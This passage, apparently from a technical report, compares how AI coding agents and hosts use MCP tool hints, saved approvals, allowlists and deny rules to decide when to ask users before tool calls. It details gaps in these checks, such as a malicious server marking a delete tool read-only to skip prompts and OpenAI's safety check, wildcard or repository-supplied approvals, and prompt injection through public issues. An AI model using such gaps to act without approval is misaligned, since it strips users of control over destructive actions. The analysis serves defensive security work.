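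Microsoft's wording is close to MCP's own position, but it doesn't show that the Copilot runtime ignores hints. It would fit equally well with a runtime that skipped the prompt for read-only tools from some servers and asked about the same tools from others. The author of the notes server should label the tools correctly but not count on the labels having any particular effect.

The session's permission level has a much clearer effect than any hint. "Manual permissions", the usual default, asks the user to confirm any action that their settings don't approve automatically. An organisation can set a different default. With "Assisted permissions", a model reviewer judges each call, and "Allow all" runs every call without asking.

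In a fresh installation on the manual level, `add_note`, `send_note` and `delete_note` should therefore all prompt the user. `search_notes` would also prompt if the runtime ignores `readOnlyHint`, but it might run without a prompt if the runtime counts read-only tools among the actions it approves automatically.

The Copilot runtime does approve some read-only terminal commands without asking the user. According to VS Code's documentation, it can approve such a command before it checks the user's terminal rules, so the command runs even if one of those rules would normally force a prompt. The runtime has better evidence for terminal commands because it can examine the command itself. When a server labels `search_notes` as read-only, the runtime can't examine the tool's code and has only the server's label to rely on. That may be why Microsoft treats the two differently, though it doesn't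 give a reason.

Microsoft's documentation is also unclear about whether Copilot sessions include a review of tool results. VS Code's general description of tool approval says a user can approve a tool to run "without approval", or approve its output "without reviewing result", and doesn't limit result review to Local sessions. But the guide for server authors connects `openWorldHint` with result review only in Local sessions and warns against expecting the same approval behaviour elsewhere. If the Copilot runtime has no equivalent, people who move their work there before February 2027 will lose a check against prompt injection and may not notice, because they would only see fewer questions.

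The table shows the documented behaviour for the notes server, assuming the user has saved no approvals. "Probably" marks an interpretation of Microsoft's wording that Microsoft doesn't confirm.

| Tool | Local, before the call | Local, result | Copilot on Manual, before the call | Copilot on Manual, result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_notes` | Probably runs | Probably no review | Open | Open |
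| `add_note` | Probably asks | Probably no review | Probably asks | Open |
| `send_note` | Probably asks | Probably review | Probably asks | Open |
| `delete_note` | Probably asks | Probably no review | Probably asks | Open |
| Any tool without labels | Probably asks | Review if MCP's default applies | Probably asks | Open |

### Copilot sessions that never ask

Some Copilot sessions skip the prompts. The editor's Agents window can start a session in a worktree, a separate working copy of the code, and VS Code's documentation states that worktree sessions always use "Allow all". Asking about each edit is less important there because the agent's edits are kept separate from the user's main files. But a worktree doesn't protect notes on a remote server, so the agent can call `delete_note` and erase the real note without anyone approving the call.

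Autopilot, a mode in which the agent keeps working until it judges the task complete, also approves all tools automatically. A server might ask for confirmation itself through elicitation, for example "Delete this note permanently?", but the Copilot runtime cancels such requests in Autopilot. VS Code's guide tells server authors not to continue with the action when that happens. The server's own check can therefore still prevent the deletion after the host has stopped prompting, but only if the server treats a cancelled question as a refusal.

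Sandboxing closes only part of the gap. VS Code's agent sandbox restricts terminal commands, even under "Allow all" and in Autopilot, but the documentation notes that the sandbox doesn't cover every tool. Since spring 2026, the editor has also been able to sandbox local MCP servers on macOS and Linux (GitHub, 2026). Limiting a local notes server's network access could stop `send_note` from reaching a mail service, but it couldn't stop `delete_note`, because the server needs write access to the notes to do its ordinary work.

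### What administrators give up by staying on Local

An organisation that relies on the documented effect of `readOnlyHint` might want to keep Local for as long as it can. From version 1.142 of the editor, administrators can use a temporary setting that makes Local the default and stops the automatic moves to Copilot.

Local gives administrators less central control because it doesn't enforce the sandbox and permission rules they can impose on the Copilot runtime. VS Code's documentation tells them to review the security consequences before they use the setting. A company that used it would keep a rule for when to ask the user that depends on labels from servers, but lose rules it had written itself. For most companies that looks like a bad trade, except as a temporary measure while they move existing work.

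GitHub Copilot is making a similar change in JetBrains' code editors. Microsoft (2026) announced in June that Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, would gradually become the default runtime there and that existing local sessions would be converted. More developers will therefore depend on how Copilot CLI handles approval.

### Copilot CLI

According to GitHub's *Allowing and denying tool use*, Copilot CLI runs read-only operations automatically by default but needs explicit approval for tools that can modify the user's system. This rule sounds as if it were about hints. GitHub's examples of read-only operations are searching, reading files and running read-only shell commands. Its examples of actions that need approval are running destructive shell commands, editing files and accessing web addresses.

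All of these are built-in abilities of the agent. GitHub doesn't explain whether an MCP tool with `readOnlyHint: true` counts as a read-only operation, so `search_notes` may or may not count as one. GitHub lists MCP tools among the things for which a user can choose "don't ask again in this repo", so at least some of them do trigger a prompt. VS Code's warning about `readOnlyHint` probably applies to Copilot CLI too, since the CLI and the editor's Copilot sessions share a runtime.

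Copilot CLI users can manually allow or deny built-in actions by kind, such as all file writing, but they specify MCP tools by server and tool name. One of GitHub's examples uses a single option to allow two tools from the same server, `create_issue` and `delete_issue`. Anyone who copies that pattern for the notes server can let `add_note` and `delete_note` run without a prompt, and GitHub describes no extra check for the destructive one.

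Other applications can use the same runtime through the Copilot SDK, and they may never show a prompt. The SDK passes each permission request to a function in the application, which returns a decision. In the sample code in GitHub's *Streaming events*, this function approves every request. A Python sample in GitHub's guide to MCP servers in the SDK does the same with a ready-made function called `approve_all`. Developers often start from samples like these, and an application that keeps the function unchanged will run both `search_notes` and `delete_note` without asking the user.

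A developer could write a better function that approves read-only tools and asks the user about the rest. The function would need the server's `readOnlyHint`, either from the permission request or from a separate lookup by the application. The SDK's MCP guide doesn't discuss hints. It describes one control, a list of the tools that the agent may use, which determines which tools are available but leaves approval to the application.

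### Copilot cloud agent: the decision moves to the administrator

Copilot cloud agent works on GitHub's servers. A user assigns it an issue, which describes a bug or task, and it prepares a pull request with the proposed changes. Nobody needs to watch it work, so a prompt mid-task might wait for hours.

GitHub's coding agent never prompts the user before calling an MCP tool, whatever the tool's `destructiveHint` value. Once a repository's administrator has configured a server, the agent uses its tools autonomously and "will not ask for your approval", as GitHub warns in its setup guide. The same applies to Copilot code review, which comments on pull requests and shares the agent's MCP configuration.

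The administrator's list of tools therefore carries all the weight. GitHub strongly recommends allowing only specific read-only tools. For the notes server, a configuration that follows this advice would look like this:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "notes": {
      "type": "local",
      "command": "notes-server",
      "args": [],
      "tools": ["search_notes"]
    }
  }
}
```

The agent can then search the notes but can't add, send or delete any. The administrator has to work out which tools are read-only. GitHub suggests looking for the list of tools in the server's documentation or code, but doesn't mention `readOnlyHint`, which would identify the read-only tools if set correctly.

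GitHub's own sample configurations for Notion (an application for notes and documents), Azure, Cloudflare and Atlassian all contain `"tools": ["*"]`, which enables every tool on the server. The sample for Azure DevOps instead names individual tools for reading work items. An administrator in a hurry may well copy the Notion sample unchanged and give an unattended agent every tool the server offers, including any that change or delete pages.

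GitHub is more careful with its own MCP server, which the cloud agent has by default. The agent connects to it with an access token that can only read the current repository. This is a stronger protection than a label, because a tool that tried to change something would lack permission, however its author had labeled it. Administrators can do the same for other services that offer read-only credentials.

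Read-only access doesn't protect the agent from hostile content. On a public repository, strangers can write issues and pull requests, and the agent reads both. If the administrator has also given it access to private notes and a tool that sends data elsewhere, it has all three parts of the lethal trifecta, with no approval prompt where a person could stop it. Administrators can at least turn off MCP tools for code review, where they are on by default, and keep them for the cloud agent.

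### Claude and Codex sessions in VS Code

Claude and Codex sessions have differently designed permission modes, and neither design is built around MCP tools. In a Claude session, the user chooses whether the agent applies its changes automatically, asks before applying them, or outlines a plan first. VS Code's short description of these modes covers edits but not what happens when the agent calls `send_note`. The hint-based defaults for Claude's connectors may not apply to a coding session in VS Code.

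In Codex sessions, the default preset lets Codex read and edit files in the workspace, the folder that the user has open, and run routine commands. Codex asks before it uses the internet or reaches anything outside the workspace. A call to a remote notes server leaves the workspace, but it is less clear whether Codex counts it as using the internet, because the call goes through an MCP connection that the user has already set up. If it does, Codex would ask before running either `search_notes` or `delete_note`, whatever their hints. The "Auto-Review" preset keeps the same boundary but sends approval requests to an automatic reviewer, and "Full Access" lets Codex use the internet without asking. Microsoft refers users of OpenAI's own extension to OpenAI's documentation.

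Organisations that manage Copilot centrally may not need to consider either set of rules, because VS Code disables Claude and Codex sessions when those managed settings apply.

### Documented use of hints compared

The table sorts the hints by what each product's documentation shows about their effect on approval. The middle column includes products that never ask the user for approval, because they have no prompt for a hint to influence.

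| Product | Uses the hint | Says it does not decide approval | Says nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| VS Code, Local sessions | `readOnlyHint` before the call; `openWorldHint` for the result | None | `destructiveHint`, `idempotentHint` |
| VS Code, Copilot sessions | None | All four, as "not permission grants"; a specific warning about `readOnlyHint` | Whether any hint still has some influence |
| Copilot CLI | None | None in its own guide; VS Code's warning probably applies | All four |
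| Copilot cloud agent and code review | None | All four, because configured tools run without approval | Whether hints have any other use |
| VS Code, Claude sessions | None | None | All four |
| VS Code, Codex sessions | None | None | All four |

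## Saved approvals, allowlists and deny rules

A saved approval can make a tool's hints irrelevant. Clicking "always allow" might approve every later call to the same server, only calls to the same tool, or only calls to that tool with the same arguments, depending on what the host matches.

The table compares these keys for ChatGPT, VS Code, Copilot CLI, Codex CLI and four other coding agents: Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI, the AI code editor Cursor, and Cline, which runs inside other editors. "Silent" again means the maker's guide doesn't cover the point.

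| Host | Key for MCP tools | How long it lasts | What wins in a conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, developer mode | Tool | One conversation | Silent |
| VS Code | Tool, or a whole server | Once, a session or permanently, depending on the tool and runtime | For terminal rules, "false" beats "true", with an exception for Copilot sessions |
| Copilot CLI | Server and tool | Once, a session, or permanently in one repository | Deny beats allow |
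| Claude Code | Server and tool; arguments only in some deny rules | Written rules last until someone removes them | Deny, then ask, then allow |
| Codex CLI | Server, connector and tool | A session, or permanently through settings | A tool's own mode beats the server's default |
| Gemini CLI | Tool; written rules can also match arguments and hints | Once, or all future sessions | The rule with the highest priority |
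| Cursor | Server and tool | Until someone edits the list | Team settings, then a file, then the in-app list |
| Cline | All MCP tools, or named tools | Until someone changes the setting | YOLO mode approves everything |

### What the host remembers

Most hosts save approvals by name. For the `search_notes` tool on the `notes` server, Copilot CLI writes the approval as `notes(search_notes)`, and Cursor writes it as `notes:search_notes`. VS Code groups tools by server, with a checkbox for each tool and one for the whole group. It saves approval of a tool call separately from approval of its result.

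Wildcards broaden an approval, sometimes in ways that are easy to miss. In Cursor's *permissions.json reference*, `notes:*` covers every tool on one server, while `*:search_notes` covers any tool with that name on any server. A newly installed server could therefore offer its own `search_notes` tool, which would run under the existing approval. Claude Code prevents this by requiring an allow rule to spell out the server's name before any wildcard, so `mcp__github__get_*` works but `mcp__*` approves nothing. A pattern such as `get_*` is an informal substitute for `readOnlyHint`, and it relies on the server's author to use "get" only for tools that read.

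Cline has the broadest saved approval, a single toggle called "Use MCP servers". Cline's *Auto Approve & YOLO Mode* says the toggle covers all MCP tools and resources, and doesn't mention hints. Cline also has a narrower control, a list of tool names for each server. Ctxo, which makes an MCP server for searching code, tells Cline users to add tools to that list as they come to trust them. All 14 of Ctxo's tools declare `readOnlyHint: true`, yet users still have to add them by hand. GitLab Duo, the coding assistant from the development platform GitLab, has one setting that lets users pre-approve either a whole server or a list of named tools.

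Gemini CLI is the only one of these hosts whose documentation describes user-written rules that match on any hint the user chooses. A rule in Google's *Policy engine* can name a server, a tool, a pattern in the arguments, and one or more hints. The following rule lets read-only tools on the notes server run without a prompt:

```toml
[[rule]]
mcpName = "notes"
toolAnnotations = { readOnlyHint = true }
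decision = "allow"
priority = 200
```

This is close to the intent of the MCP specification, because the user decides which server's hints to trust. With `mcpName = "*"`, the same rule would rely on hints from every server. A rule with only a server name and `decision = "allow"` allows every tool that server offers, regardless of the hints.

Missing hints also cause problems here, because a rule matches only if the hints it lists are "present in the tool's annotations". A rule that requires a prompt for tools with `destructiveHint: true` probably doesn't match a `delete_note` tool whose author left the hint out. If the user also has a lower-priority rule that allows all of the server's tools, `delete_note` would then run without a prompt. It is safer to allow only tools marked read-only and prompt for everything else.

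### How long an approval lasts

ChatGPT's developer mode keeps saved approvals for the shortest time. Users can save an approval or refusal for one tool, and ChatGPT applies it for the rest of the conversation. Someone who saves an approval for `delete_note` to clear out one shopping list may see no prompt for other deletions in that conversation. ChatGPT asks again in a new conversation or after the user refreshes the current one.

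Coding agents often tie approvals to a repository. Claude Code saves approvals for terminal commands in a settings file at the repository's root, and they apply to later sessions anywhere in that repository. An approval to edit files ends with the session. Copilot CLI can save approvals for commands, file writes and MCP tools by repository, or by folder if the user isn't in a repository. This boundary is sensible for code but makes less sense for a remote notes server, because `delete_note` erases the same notes whichever repository the user has open. A user who approved the tool in one repository is asked again in a second, even though the risk hasn't changed.

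VS Code saves permanent approvals from Copilot sessions on the machine that runs the agent. If the user chooses "Always Allow" while working on a remote machine, the local settings don't change. "Always Allow Fetching" approves later requests to a site, but not the site's responses.

In Gemini CLI, where a permanent approval ("Allow for all future sessions") applies depends on the mode in which the user gave it. An approval from the default mode carries over to the more permissive modes but not to plan mode, which is for read-only research. An approval from plan mode applies everywhere, because Google treats it as a deliberate decision to trust the tool. An approval from yolo mode, where every tool runs without asking, does not apply in the stricter modes.

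Codex CLI has a mode for connected apps that doesn't let users save approvals. *The Writes Mode* (Vaughan, 2026) describes this mode, which OpenAI merged in July 2026. Tools marked read-only run without a prompt. All other tools prompt the user, with no option to remember the answer for the session or permanently. Vaughan, who runs an independent knowledge base on Codex, points out that one "yes" therefore can't approve later changes. But a user who wants to add thirty notes has to answer thirty prompts.

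Undoing an approval can be harder than giving one. VS Code has a command that clears every saved tool approval. GitHub Copilot CLI's `/reset-allowed-tools` command clears the current session's permissions and the saved tool approvals for the current repository. Approvals in other repositories remain until the user runs the command there or edits a configuration file.

### When two rules match the same call

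Suppose a user allows every tool on the notes server but adds a rule to ask before `delete_note`. Both rules match a deletion. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so it prompts the user. Docker Agent, a tool for running agents from the software company Docker, checks deny rules first, then allow rules, then ask rules, according to Docker's *Permissions*. The same two rules therefore let it delete the note without asking.

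Claude Code also applies deny rules first regardless of how specific each rule is, so a user can't deny a whole server and then allow one of its tools. The only exception is that a mod, an add-on that can take part in permission checks, can approve a call that a deny rule blocks, provided the machine has no managed settings and the session doesn't use a Team or Enterprise login.

Gemini CLI leaves the order to whoever writes the rules. Each rule has a priority from 0 to 999, and each source of rules has a base number:

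`final priority = base + (rule's priority / 1000)`

The fraction is always below 1, so a rule can never outrank one from a higher tier. Google's table of tiers gives the user's rules a base of 4 and the administrator's a base of 5, so a user's rule at priority 999 has a value of 4.999 and ranks below an administrator's rule at priority 0. Within the user's tier, the ask rule for `delete_note` needs a higher priority than the allow rule for the server. Google also warns against underscores in the server's name, because Gemini CLI may then misread which server a rule refers to and the rule can fail without any message.

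Lists that control which tools the model can use can also conflict. According to OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol* guide, Codex CLI keeps only the tools in `enabled_tools` and then removes any in `disabled_tools`, so a tool on both lists is off. OpenAI's *示例配置*, a sample configuration in Chinese, enables `list_issues` on a GitHub server and disables `delete_issue`. Copilot CLI has a similar pair of options, but it ignores `--excluded-tools` if the user also gives `--available-tools`. If someone makes all four notes tools available and excludes `delete_note`, that tool stays available. A separate `--deny-tool` rule would block calls to it.

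Many hosts also have a mode that approves everything, and users may expect their stricter rules to still apply in it. Copilot CLI enforces deny rules even under `--allow-all`. Anthropic's software kit for building agents on Claude Code applies both deny and ask rules in `bypassPermissions` mode. Cline's YOLO mode approves all MCP tools and, in Cline's words, "disables all safety checks". In VS Code, a user can bar a tool from automatic approval, which should "always require manual approval" and removes the option to save an approval for that tool. But the "Allow all" level runs every call without confirmation, and VS Code's documentation doesn't explain what happens when a session at that level calls a barred tool.

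For terminal commands, a VS Code user can set a command to `false` to force a prompt, and that rule normally overrides both a `true` rule and an approval for the session. In Copilot sessions, however, the runtime approves read-only commands early, even when they match a `false` rule. The same applies to sandboxed commands, and the experimental setting that ignores the built-in rules doesn't change this. For example, if a user sets `cat`, which prints a file's contents, to `false` because some files contain passwords, the command can still print them without a prompt if the runtime counts it as read-only. Since a `false` rule can only trigger a prompt, a user who needs to block a command has to use something else, such as a hook (a script that runs before each tool call and can refuse it).

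In Claude Code, by contrast, read-only commands run without a prompt by default, but an ask rule for one of them brings the prompt back. By default, sandboxed commands also run without a prompt, even when a general rule requires asking about all terminal commands, but a specific ask rule, such as one for `git push`, still produces a prompt.

### A tool that both reads and deletes

Keys based on names work badly when one tool does several jobs. Suppose an issue tracker offers a single tool, `manage_issue`, with an argument called `action` that can be "read" or "delete". The model reads an issue, the user sees a harmless request and chooses "always allow", and a week later the model calls the same tool to delete an issue. Whether the user gets a prompt depends on the key:

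| Key of the saved approval | Delete an issue | Read a different issue |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Runs | Runs |
| Server and tool | Runs | Runs |
| Server, tool and hints | Runs | Runs |
| Server, tool and all arguments | Asks | Asks |
| Server, tool and the value of `action` | Asks | Runs |

Only the last key gives the result most users would want. Adding hints to the key doesn't help, because the hints are the same for both calls. The server sends them with the list of tools, before the model has chosen any arguments.

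No choice of hints fixes this. The accurate labels are `readOnlyHint: false` and `destructiveHint: true`, because the tool *may* delete. But with those labels the user gets a prompt before every read, and someone who has approved ten harmless reads is likely to click "always allow". The tool can then delete without a prompt too.

A saved approval for `manage_issue` in VS Code, Copilot CLI or Cursor would normally cover the deletion, as would Cline's toggle. ChatGPT's developer mode would probably ask for approval, because a week later the user is likely to be in a new conversation, but in the same conversation it would run the deletion without asking.

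Codex CLI may catch the deletion in a different way. OpenAI states that a tool with a destructive label always requires approval, even if it also has a read-only label. If `manage_issue` is labeled accurately, Codex should prompt for the deletion and for every read as well. "Always" is harder to reconcile with Codex's per-tool settings, one of which is called `approve`, and with its option to remember an approval for the session. The code is a better guide than OpenAI's wording to which takes precedence.

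Claude Code can tell the two calls apart, though only to refuse one of them. The user can start it with a deny rule for one value of the argument:

```
claude --disallowedTools "mcp__tracker__manage_issue(action:delete)"
```

The rule has to be on the command line, because Claude Code skips MCP rules with parentheses when it loads a settings file and lists them as invalid. Claude Code compares the value exactly as the model sent it, so if the tracker also accepts "DELETE", or deletes when the model leaves out `action`, the rule won't match those calls. It also can't match an argument nested inside another. Someone would have to write a hook to handle these variants, and the hook could also prompt the user instead of refusing the call as the deny rule does.

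In Gemini CLI, the user can write the rule the other way round and allow only reads:

```toml
[[rule]]
mcpName = "tracker"
toolName = "manage_issue"
argsPattern = '"action":"read"'
decision = "allow"
priority = 200
```

If another rule requires a prompt for every other action on the tracker, it covers "delete" and any action the developer adds later. This is safer than listing the dangerous actions, because the user doesn't have to think of them all. It works only if the user hasn't already saved an approval for the whole tool.

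Anthropic doesn't let allow rules match arguments in this way because one harmless value doesn't show that the whole call is safe. The objection is fair: if `manage_issue` had a second argument that closed the issue after reading it, the Gemini rule above would allow a call that used it. The pattern also searches all the arguments as one string, so a nested field called `action` could match by accident. The risk looks small for a tool with one meaningful argument, but the user has to know the tool well enough to judge.

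Cursor's looser solution is its Auto-review mode, in which a model reviews MCP calls and the user can give it instructions in ordinary language. One of Cursor's example instructions is to reject delete operations so that the user can look at them first. A reviewer that sees the arguments could tell "read" from "delete" without a special rule. However, Cursor calls such instructions "steering, not enforcement", and the reviewer can still approve a call that the user told it to reject.

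The simplest fix is for the tracker's developer to offer `read_issue` and `delete_issue` as separate tools, as Anthropic's directory already requires. Each tool can then have accurate hints, and an approval by name covers only one kind of action.

### Approvals that arrive with a repository

A project can carry approvals that someone else wrote. Cursor combines the entries from a permissions file in the user's own folder with those from one in the project, and it recommends committing the project's file so that teammates share its rules. A stranger's repository could therefore contain the entry `*:*`, which allows every tool on every server. Cursor's reference documentation doesn't describe a separate step for the user to accept the project's entries. However, Cursor applies allowlists only in certain modes, and team settings can override them.

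Claude Code doesn't apply a project's allow rules until the user has accepted a dialog that lists them. It applies the project's deny and ask rules immediately, since they can only make it stricter. This seems right, because a stranger's "never delete" rule does the user little harm, but an "always allow" rule could lead to the loss of their notes. Gemini CLI avoids this problem for now because, according to Google's documentation, its rules for individual projects have no effect.

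### What administrators can override

In Claude Code, rules in an organisation's managed settings override those from users, projects and the command line. An administrator can also make managed settings the only source of permission rules. If the organisation has set a connector's tool to "ask" and that setting reaches the session, Claude Code prompts before every call, even if the user has allowed the tool. It also prompts in auto mode, where a model reviewer normally decides, and in `bypassPermissions` mode.

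In VS Code, administrators can set a default permission level for new sessions, but users can still switch to any other level the organisation allows. To keep users from choosing "Allow all", administrators have to block that level. Organisations can also require manual approval for particular tools. GitHub offers a narrower control for Copilot CLI, which lets administrators on Business and Enterprise plans block the options that allow everything.

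Gemini CLI reads an administrator's rules from a protected folder. On macOS and Linux, it ignores those rules unless the root user owns the folder and other users can't change its contents. This check stops ordinary users from adding rules there, but a mistake in the folder's permissions can also disable a company's ban on `delete_note`. For enterprise customers, Google's *Enterprise Admin Controls* describes a central console whose settings users can't override locally.

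In Cursor, team settings replace the user's allowlist, which can make a saved approval useless. Hitchcock (2026), in *Mcp(...) allowlist entries are written but never matched*, reported that Cursor's command-line agent prompted before every call to an issue tracker's tools, although he had chosen "AllowList" and the entries were in his configuration file. Approvals for terminal commands in the same file worked. A respondent in the thread explained that Hitchcock's organisation managed its MCP settings centrally, so the agent followed the team's rule and never consulted his personal MCP entries. The administrator had to give the server a matching name in the team's settings. The respondent agreed that the prompt shouldn't offer an option that has no effect.

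### When the tool changes after the approval

An approval keyed to a tool's name still matches after the tool's behavior changes. For example, a user might approve `search_notes` before the server's developer updates it to also erase notes older than a year and correctly marks it as destructive. The approval guides for VS Code, Copilot CLI, Cursor and Gemini CLI don't describe any saved approval that lapses when a tool's description, arguments or hints change. ChatGPT's developer mode limits the damage because its approvals end with the conversation. It also picks up new tools and descriptions only when the user refreshes the app, but OpenAI doesn't say whether a refresh clears a remembered choice.

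Rules that read the hints do better. The Gemini CLI rule that allows read-only tools on the notes server stops matching once Gemini CLI receives the new label. In Codex CLI, the destructive label should bring back the approval prompt. An administrator can also make an app's destructive tools unavailable in Codex by setting `destructive_enabled` to false, according to Vaughan's *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*.

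All of this depends on an honest developer. A malicious one could change the code behind `search_notes` without changing its definition, and a host that compared the whole definition with the one the user had approved would find no difference. An approval that expires gives the user another chance to notice, but the new prompt will still describe the same harmless search.

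## Open-source hosts: what the code does with hints

Source code can show details that vendors' guides seldom explain, such as how a host treats a tool with no labels. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the code of 41 open-source hosts and agent SDKs in *When Neither Side Confirms*. They had AI coding agents trace what each program does with an ordinary MCP tool call in a fresh installation. In 39 of the 41, labelling a tool destructive made no difference.

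Codex CLI is the only host in the study that relies mainly on hints to decide whether to ask the user. VS Code relies on them less. It prompts before most MCP calls, but not before calls to tools marked read-only, which supports the likely reading of Microsoft's guide to Local sessions. It also skips the prompt for sandboxed servers, so someone who sandboxes a local notes server for safety may lose the prompt before `delete_note`, which the sandbox can't stop.

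### Codex CLI's rule

According to Yao and colleagues, Codex prompts unless a tool is marked read-only and not destructive, or marked not destructive and closed-world. With R for read-only, D for destructive and O for open-world, the rule simplifies in two steps:

```
ask = not [ (R and not D) or (not D and not O) ]
    = not [ not D and (R or not O) ]
    = D or (not R and O)
```

The second line factors out the non-destructive condition, which both exceptions share, and the third applies the negation. Codex therefore prompts the user when a tool is destructive, or when it both makes changes and reaches outside systems. It does not use `idempotentHint` in this decision.

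The table applies the rule to the notes server, to a tool with contradictory labels and to a tool with none.

| Tool | R | D | O | not R and O | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_notes` | true | false | false | false | Runs |
| `add_note` | false | false | false | false | Runs |
| `send_note` | false | false | true | true | Asks |
| `delete_note` | false | true | false | false | Asks |
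| Marked both read-only and destructive | true | true | false | false | Asks |
| No labels | false | true | true | true | Asks |

The last row uses MCP's defaults. For a read-only tool such as `search_notes`, Codex presumably treats a missing `destructiveHint` as false. Otherwise, it would prompt the user before every search if the tool were labelled only `readOnlyHint: true`.

Unusually, Codex lets an agent call `add_note` without asking the user, because the tool only adds notes inside the notes server and destroys nothing. ChatGPT's developer mode asks before any tool that isn't read-only. The tool's author has to set both `destructiveHint: false` and `openWorldHint: false`. If either is missing, Codex falls back on the cautious default and asks.

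`send_note` triggers a prompt because it is open-world, whether or not its author considers an email destructive. But `openWorldHint` has no effect on read-only tools in Codex. If a search were marked open-world because it returns text written by strangers, Codex still would not ask about it, whereas a Local session in VS Code would probably hold the result for review.

When a tool's labels contradict each other, treating it as destructive is sensible, because a mistake leads only to one needless question. This doesn't protect against a malicious author, who would leave the destructive label off. An author could get `delete_note` past the rule in two ways, by marking it read-only or by marking it both non-destructive and closed-world.

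Codex has applied the rule to custom servers since February 2026, when OpenAI removed a check that had limited the rule to apps connected through OpenAI's own service. The rule depends only on the labels, so Codex treats a server that the user found on the internet the same as one that OpenAI has reviewed.

Vaughan seems too optimistic in arguing that Codex's sandbox and model reviewer protect users even from a server with fraudulent hints. The sandbox doesn't cover remote servers. The reviewer handles only requests for approval, so it never checks a call that a false label has exempted from approval.

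### What Codex does when a label is missing

For fully labelled tools, Codex applied the same rule in early 2026 as in the version that Yao and colleagues read. The two versions differ in how they handle missing labels, which Codex once treated as a reason to run the tool.

The earlier rule comes from a code change titled *fix(core): require approval for destructive MCP tool calls (#12353)*. Judging by its number, it dates from late February 2026. After that change, Codex decided as follows:

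1. If `destructiveHint` is explicitly true, ask.
2. If `readOnlyHint` is explicitly false and `openWorldHint` is explicitly true, ask.
3. Otherwise, run the tool.

A missing hint is neither true nor false in the code, so it fails all of these tests. A tool with no hints therefore reaches the third step and runs. Before the change, Codex was even more permissive, because it asked only if `readOnlyHint` was explicitly false and one of the other two hints was explicitly true.

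Here are the results for `delete_note` with different labels:

| Labels that the author set | Before the change | After the change | In the study's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Runs | Runs | Asks |
| `readOnlyHint: false` | Runs | Runs | Asks |
| `destructiveHint: true` | Runs | Asks | Asks |
| `readOnlyHint: true`, `destructiveHint: true` | Runs | Asks | Asks |
| `readOnlyHint: false`, `destructiveHint: true` | Asks | Asks | Asks |

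If an author honestly added only the most relevant label, `destructiveHint: true`, the tool ran without a prompt under the old rule, but the new rule prompts the user (third row). If an author correctly declared that a tool was not read-only and added no other hint, the tool still ran without a prompt after the change (second row).

These results apply to `auto` mode, in which the decision to ask the user depends on the hints. According to Zeng's *Configuration* (2026), under the order of precedence that OpenAI adopted in April, `auto` applies to a tool on a custom server when neither the tool nor the server has its own setting.

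Codex seems to have become stricter in the spring. In *Codex CLI 0.125.0-alpha.3 cancels MCP tool calls under read-only/workspace-write sandbox*, a user reports that `codex exec`, which runs without an interactive user, cancelled harmless calls, including a search of OpenAI's own documentation. The same calls worked when the user gave Codex full access. We would expect this if Codex had begun asking the user about tools without suitable labels, because nobody can answer during such a run. But the report doesn't establish what labels the tools had, so it is only indirect evidence.

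A change proposed that spring would have loosened approval again, letting tools from custom servers skip it in `auto` mode if their hints were missing or empty. A table in Vaughan's July post shows `auto` running tools that have no hints without asking, which fits either that proposal or the February code. Vaughan had earlier written that a search tool with no hints would trigger prompts, so the two accounts can't both describe the same version.

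The later code reading is the best evidence of what Codex does now. Yao and colleagues, who describe a specific version of the source, found that Codex prompts the user unless a tool's labels mark it as safe, so a tool without labels triggers a prompt in `auto` mode. Codex's behavior in live runs with a tool that deletes notes matched this reading.

Codex now treats missing labels as a sign of risk, which matches MCP's defaults, but it did not in February. OpenAI's documentation fits both versions. It states that Codex can ask for approval when an app's tool calls "advertise side effects", but doesn't specify what happens when a tool has no labels.

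Many servers have no hints at all, and a prompt that takes one click to answer in an interactive session can make an unattended task fail, which is a reasonable argument for the more permissive treatment. But OpenAI's directory rejects servers whose tools lack the three hints that Codex uses, so missing hints should be concentrated on custom servers, which nobody at OpenAI has reviewed. Exempting those servers would remove prompts where they are most useful.

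Users can avoid depending on the version by setting `default_tools_approval_mode` to `prompt` for a server. The hints then can't remove the prompt, but users also have to respond to prompts for searches.

### Saved approvals and OpenAI's safety service

According to OpenAI's documentation, a destructive tool always requires approval, but in the code from spring 2026, the user did not always see a prompt.

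In `auto` mode, Codex checked the hints first and ran the call if the rule didn't require approval. If the rule did require it, an approval that the user had saved earlier in the session was enough. After a user chose "Allow for this session" on the first `delete_note` call, Codex could therefore delete more notes in that session without asking again.

In `approve` mode, which the user can set for a tool or server, Codex first consulted a safety service on OpenAI's servers if the hints called for approval. As *add(core): arc_monitor (#13936)* describes, Codex sends the service the proposed call, relevant parts of the conversation, and any policy. Depending on the answer, Codex runs the call, asks the user to approve it, or blocks it. If the user has turned on the model reviewer, the approval request can go to that reviewer instead.

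A later change added the same check to `auto` mode with full access, where Codex had previously run every MCP call without asking. A destructive call there still produced no prompt unless the service requested one.

The hints determined which calls the service examined. If a server falsely marked `delete_note` as read-only, the call skipped both the prompt and the safety check. In that version, the same thing happened if the server left out all the labels.

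The code shows when Codex contacts the service and how it handles each answer, but not how well the service judges risk. That judgement happens on OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI can change how it works without releasing a new version of Codex. One automated test in the repository supplies a made-up answer with a risk score of 96 and checks that Codex cancels the call. The test doesn't show how often the service would give such an answer.

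According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the policy that the model reviewer follows is in Codex's public repository. A reader can see from the policy what the reviewer is supposed to do, but can't predict from it how a language model will judge a particular call.

### Running read-only calls in parallel

Codex also uses `readOnlyHint` to save time. According to Vaughan's *MCP readOnlyHint in Codex CLI*, Codex began running read-only MCP calls concurrently in version 0.134.0, released on 26 May 2026.

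A model can request several tool calls in one turn. If the user has set `supports_parallel_tool_calls` for a server, Codex runs all of that server's tools concurrently, whatever their labels. Otherwise, it runs the calls to tools marked `readOnlyHint: true` together and the rest, including calls to tools without the hint, one at a time, in order.

Vaughan's example has three lookups that take 500 milliseconds each and one write that takes 200. Run one after another, they take 1,700 milliseconds. He estimates about 700 with the new feature, which would be right if the write ran before or after the lookups. But he also writes that neither group waits for the other, which would make the total about 500.

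The discrepancy can affect results as well as speed. Suppose the model calls `add_note` and `search_notes` in the same turn. If the two groups overlap, the search may finish before the server adds the note and so miss it, even though both tools are labeled accurately.

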